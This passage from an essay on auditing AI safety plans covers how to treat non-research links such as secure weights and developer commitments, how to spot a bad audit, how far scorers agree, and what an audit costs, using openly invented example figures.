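Few companies could show this from their record. An auditor who started with no idea how reliable a developer was would need to see it hold back all of 18 failing models before the best estimate of its reliability reached 95%. If the risk after a failure were unknown, and so could be as high as 100%, the confidence needed would rise to about 99%.

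It may be easier to reduce the damage from a failure than to become more certain that people will behave. If a backup lowered the risk after a failure from 20% to 5%, the writers would need only 75% confidence. If it lowered the risk to below 2%, they could exclude the link. But if the technical risk were above 2% even when the assumption held, no amount of confidence in the developer would be enough.

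### Both plans under each treatment

Applying a single treatment to every non-research link shows how much the choice of treatment matters. The third row of this table covers the case where nobody has accepted any of the links.

| Treatment | Coverage reported | Project ranked first | Claim a safety case may make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Plan 1: 3 of 4 research links; Plan 2: 2 of 4; both on stated assumptions | Plan 1 (0.10 against 0.05) | The system is safe enough if the listed assumptions are true |
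| Probability | The same research counts, with a 0.10 chance of success for Plan 1 and 0.18 for Plan 2 | Plan 2 (0.03 against 0.02) | The overall risk is below the limit, if confidence in the assumptions is high enough |
| Unowned gap | Plan 1: 3 of 7 links, with 3 unowned; Plan 2: 2 of 6, with 2 unowned | None, because flags don't show how much a link matters | No claim that depends on the gap, until someone supplies the missing evidence |
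| Scope exclusion | Plan 1: 3 of 4 (75%); Plan 2: 2 of 4 (50%) | Plan 1, with no warning that this depends on unexamined links | Only a narrower claim that would survive the failure of the link, such as "our tests detect this fault" |

Applying the order of decisions gives a fuller result. Suppose the head of security has accepted responsibility for the weights, and a testing manager for the tests in Plan 2. Outsiders can check both. Nobody has agreed to block the release of a failing model, and no single person could provide enough time. The ranges and central estimates are invented.

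| Link | Needed by | Treatment | Range | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights stay secure | Both plans | Assumption, with a range | 0.6–0.9 | 0.8 |
| The developer holds back a failing model | Plan 1 | Range, with a flag | 0.3–0.7 | 0.5 |
| There is enough time | Plan 1 | Range, with a flag | 0.3–0.7 | 0.5 |
| The developer runs the agreed tests | Plan 2 | Assumption, with a range | 0.6–0.9 | 0.75 |

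If the links are independent, Plan 1 has a 0.10 chance of success (range 0.03 to 0.22) and Plan 2 has a 0.18 chance (range 0.11 to 0.24). The ends of each range are extreme cases, calculated with every link at its lowest value or every link at its highest.

Plan 2's project ranks first on the central estimates. With the other figures unchanged, Plan 1's project would overtake it if both of Plan 1's flagged links had probabilities above about 0.61. Those values are inside the ranges, so the auditor should print that condition beside the ranking. A safety case under Plan 2 could claim that a system is safe enough given two assumptions, each with a named owner, as long as confidence in them is above the threshold. Under Plan 1, the writers couldn't yet claim that the company will keep a dangerous model off the market. Because the developer link is flagged, a funder would also know to look at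 the work on the board or the law, which added more than either research project in the earlier example.

### Signs of a bad audit

Coverage can rise because someone started a new program or because the auditor dropped some links. If the auditor of Plan 1 counted all seven links one year and only the four research links the next, coverage would rise from 43% to 75% without any new work. To detect this, a reader can score the new year's programs against the old list of links. If coverage is still 43%, the change of scope caused the whole increase.

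AI companies' safety policies have a similar problem. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the policies of 12 companies and found that some commitments had become weaker in later versions. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them. An auditor should keep such a log for every link they add, remove, split or reword.

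Assumptions without owners are another bad sign. A reader can check for them by repeating the ownership check for the people named in the audit. Missing owners are likely to be common. Of the 12 policies that Stelling and colleagues scored, seven received 0% for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also 0%. They add that it is often unclear who makes the final decision on major steps such as a pause. Many flags may therefore be accurate, but a long list of assumptions with no flags is suspicious.

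If every probability is near one half, the estimators may have had no evidence and simply chosen the middle. A funder can then learn little more from their figures than the number of links in each plan. A funder can check whether the ranking depends on the estimates by replacing every probability with 0.5. In the invented example, the two projects would then tie at 0.0125. Plan 2's lead therefore depends on the judgement that its developer is more likely than not to run the agreed tests, and a funder should ask for the evidence behind that judgement. An estimate of 0.5 can also be right, as when strong evidence points both ways. The estimators should be able to say what new evidence would move it to 0.3 or 0.7.

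A flag that stays the same from one edition to the next may mean that the problem is hard or that the auditor copied the old text. The dates of the searches usually show which. If the auditor has contacted possible owners since the last edition, the record should show whom they asked and what they were told. If the newest date is two years old, nobody has checked the flag since then, and an owner may have come forward without the auditor noticing.

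Two auditors working independently can find problems that these tests miss. Each auditor splits the plan into links, and they then compare their lists, because a different split would change every later count. After agreeing on one list, they separately choose the treatments, look for owners and answer the threshold questions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also recommends individual assessment before group discussion.

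Two large scoring projects suggest how much agreement to expect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates what AI companies disclose, and its pairs of scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 judgements. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) rates the conduct of 16 companies on 30 indicators, and its two scorers agreed on 75.6% of the 480 results. Ambiguous wording in the commitments was a major cause of the disagreements. Auditors of institutional links will probably face the same difficulty. If they disagree because a statement is vague, they should rewrite it and score it again. If they read the statement the same way but weigh the evidence differently, they should report both answers in the audit.

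A summary statistic can mislead when there are only a few links. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven ways of governing AI systems on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.53, 0.63 or 0.74, depending on how heavily the calculation penalised large disagreements. One more exact match would have raised the highest figure to 0.87. The paper therefore reports the raw counts as well. Plans 1 and 2 have only four different non-research links between them, so their auditors should skip the statistic and list each disagreement.

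Agreement between auditors doesn't prove that they are right, because two people from the same team may make the same mistake. Government Analysis Function guidance requires the person who checks an analysis to be independent of the person who produced it, with more independence when more depends on the result. For an audit that will guide a large grant, at least one auditor should come from outside the funder and the organisations it supports.

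### Cost and competence

The most practical objection to recording eight fields for every link is the time it would take in a survey of the whole field. The external review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months for a single argument, but the auditor needs records only for non-research links, not for every paper or research agenda. A survey of ten plans with six such links each would need at most 60 records, and fewer if the plans shared links such as secure weights. At two hours each, 60 records would take 120 hours. Arb Research spent about two hours on each of its roughly 70 agendas, so the records might take nearly as long as the rest of such a survey. Waiting for owners to reply would take longer still.

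The auditor can save work by matching the effort to the decision. *The AQuA Book* says that nobody needs to spend months checking a simple analysis that will have little influence. On a first pass, the auditor could fill in only the statement, the plans that need the link, the owner and the consequence if false, then complete the other fields for links that could change the ranking or the safety conclusion. DeepMind's reviewers similarly said that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early for its missing information and asked for it before analysing the rest. A survey that only describes current research, without claiming to cover any plan, doesn't need the records.

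The other objection is that experts on AI research aren't competent to judge boards, regulators and governments, but much of the record doesn't require them to. A machine learning researcher can read a policy, see whether it names anyone who can block a release, and ask that person whether they have accepted the job. Stelling and colleagues used published documents to produce 780 scores, each with quotations and reasons that readers can check. They warn that a company may not do what it has committed to in writing.

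Outsiders who rely on documents will miss things. When companies received their draft scores for the transparency index, they clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their disclosures for an average of 18.9 of the 100 indicators. An auditor should likewise send each record to the people named in it before publishing it. The auditor should correct factual mistakes but keep the final say on the range, because a company has an interest in looking reliable.

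Some questions do need a specialist. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety policy, but according to Stelling and colleagues it remains unclear what counts as a violation. An auditor shouldn't guess how strongly that law would influence a board. They could ask a lawyer whether the chance that the developer holds back a failing model is above the threshold, which is much easier to answer than a request for an exact probability. If nobody suitable is available, the auditor can enter a range from 0 to 1 and report the threshold without saying whether the chance is above it. Leaving the link out would rank the projects as if the board were certain to act, which the auditor has no basis for assuming.
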